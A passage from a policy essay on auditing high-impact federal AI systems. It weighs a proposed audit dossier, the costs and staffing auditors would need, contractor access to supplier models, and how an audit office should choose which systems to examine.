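The dossier would improve on an inventory entry because it would be part of the official record that a court reviews. A café owner could use it to argue that the city never tested the system on cafés like hers. The presumption carries more risk. A system can pass an audit with 97% accuracy and still be wrong about her pavement, so judges would still have to ask for the reasons in her own case.

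### Whether auditors could do the work

Caputo says his plan would fail if the cost of audits rose as fast as the complexity of the systems. The dossier would then be one more layer of paperwork. He expects audit costs to rise more slowly than complexity, because checking work usually costs less than producing it and auditors can reuse a good test on many systems.

If an outside audit of one system took one person 20 weeks, auditing all 445 high-impact uses would take 8,900 weeks, or more than 190 people working for a year. Auditors would have to repeat some of the work after important updates. Caputo accepts that GAO and the inspectors general would need more technical staff, and that Congress has few people to read their findings. Agencies are short of expertise too. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of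 2025.

AI could greatly reduce part of this work. A model could read every published assessment in an afternoon and flag the blank fields, but it could not establish whether a test described in an assessment took place without access to the system and its logs. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses whose origin is known, and an auditor's right to see an agency's files doesn't necessarily extend to a supplier's model. Houston's school district, for example, could not see the formulas used to score its own teachers. Agencies would have to write audit rights into their contracts, as Caputo recommends, for the dossier to be much more than the supplier's own account.

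An audit office that can examine only twenty systems a year should choose some of them from the 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but agencies declared are not. Agencies do not have to apply the seven safeguards to those uses, and a wrong label is most likely to go unnoticed among them.
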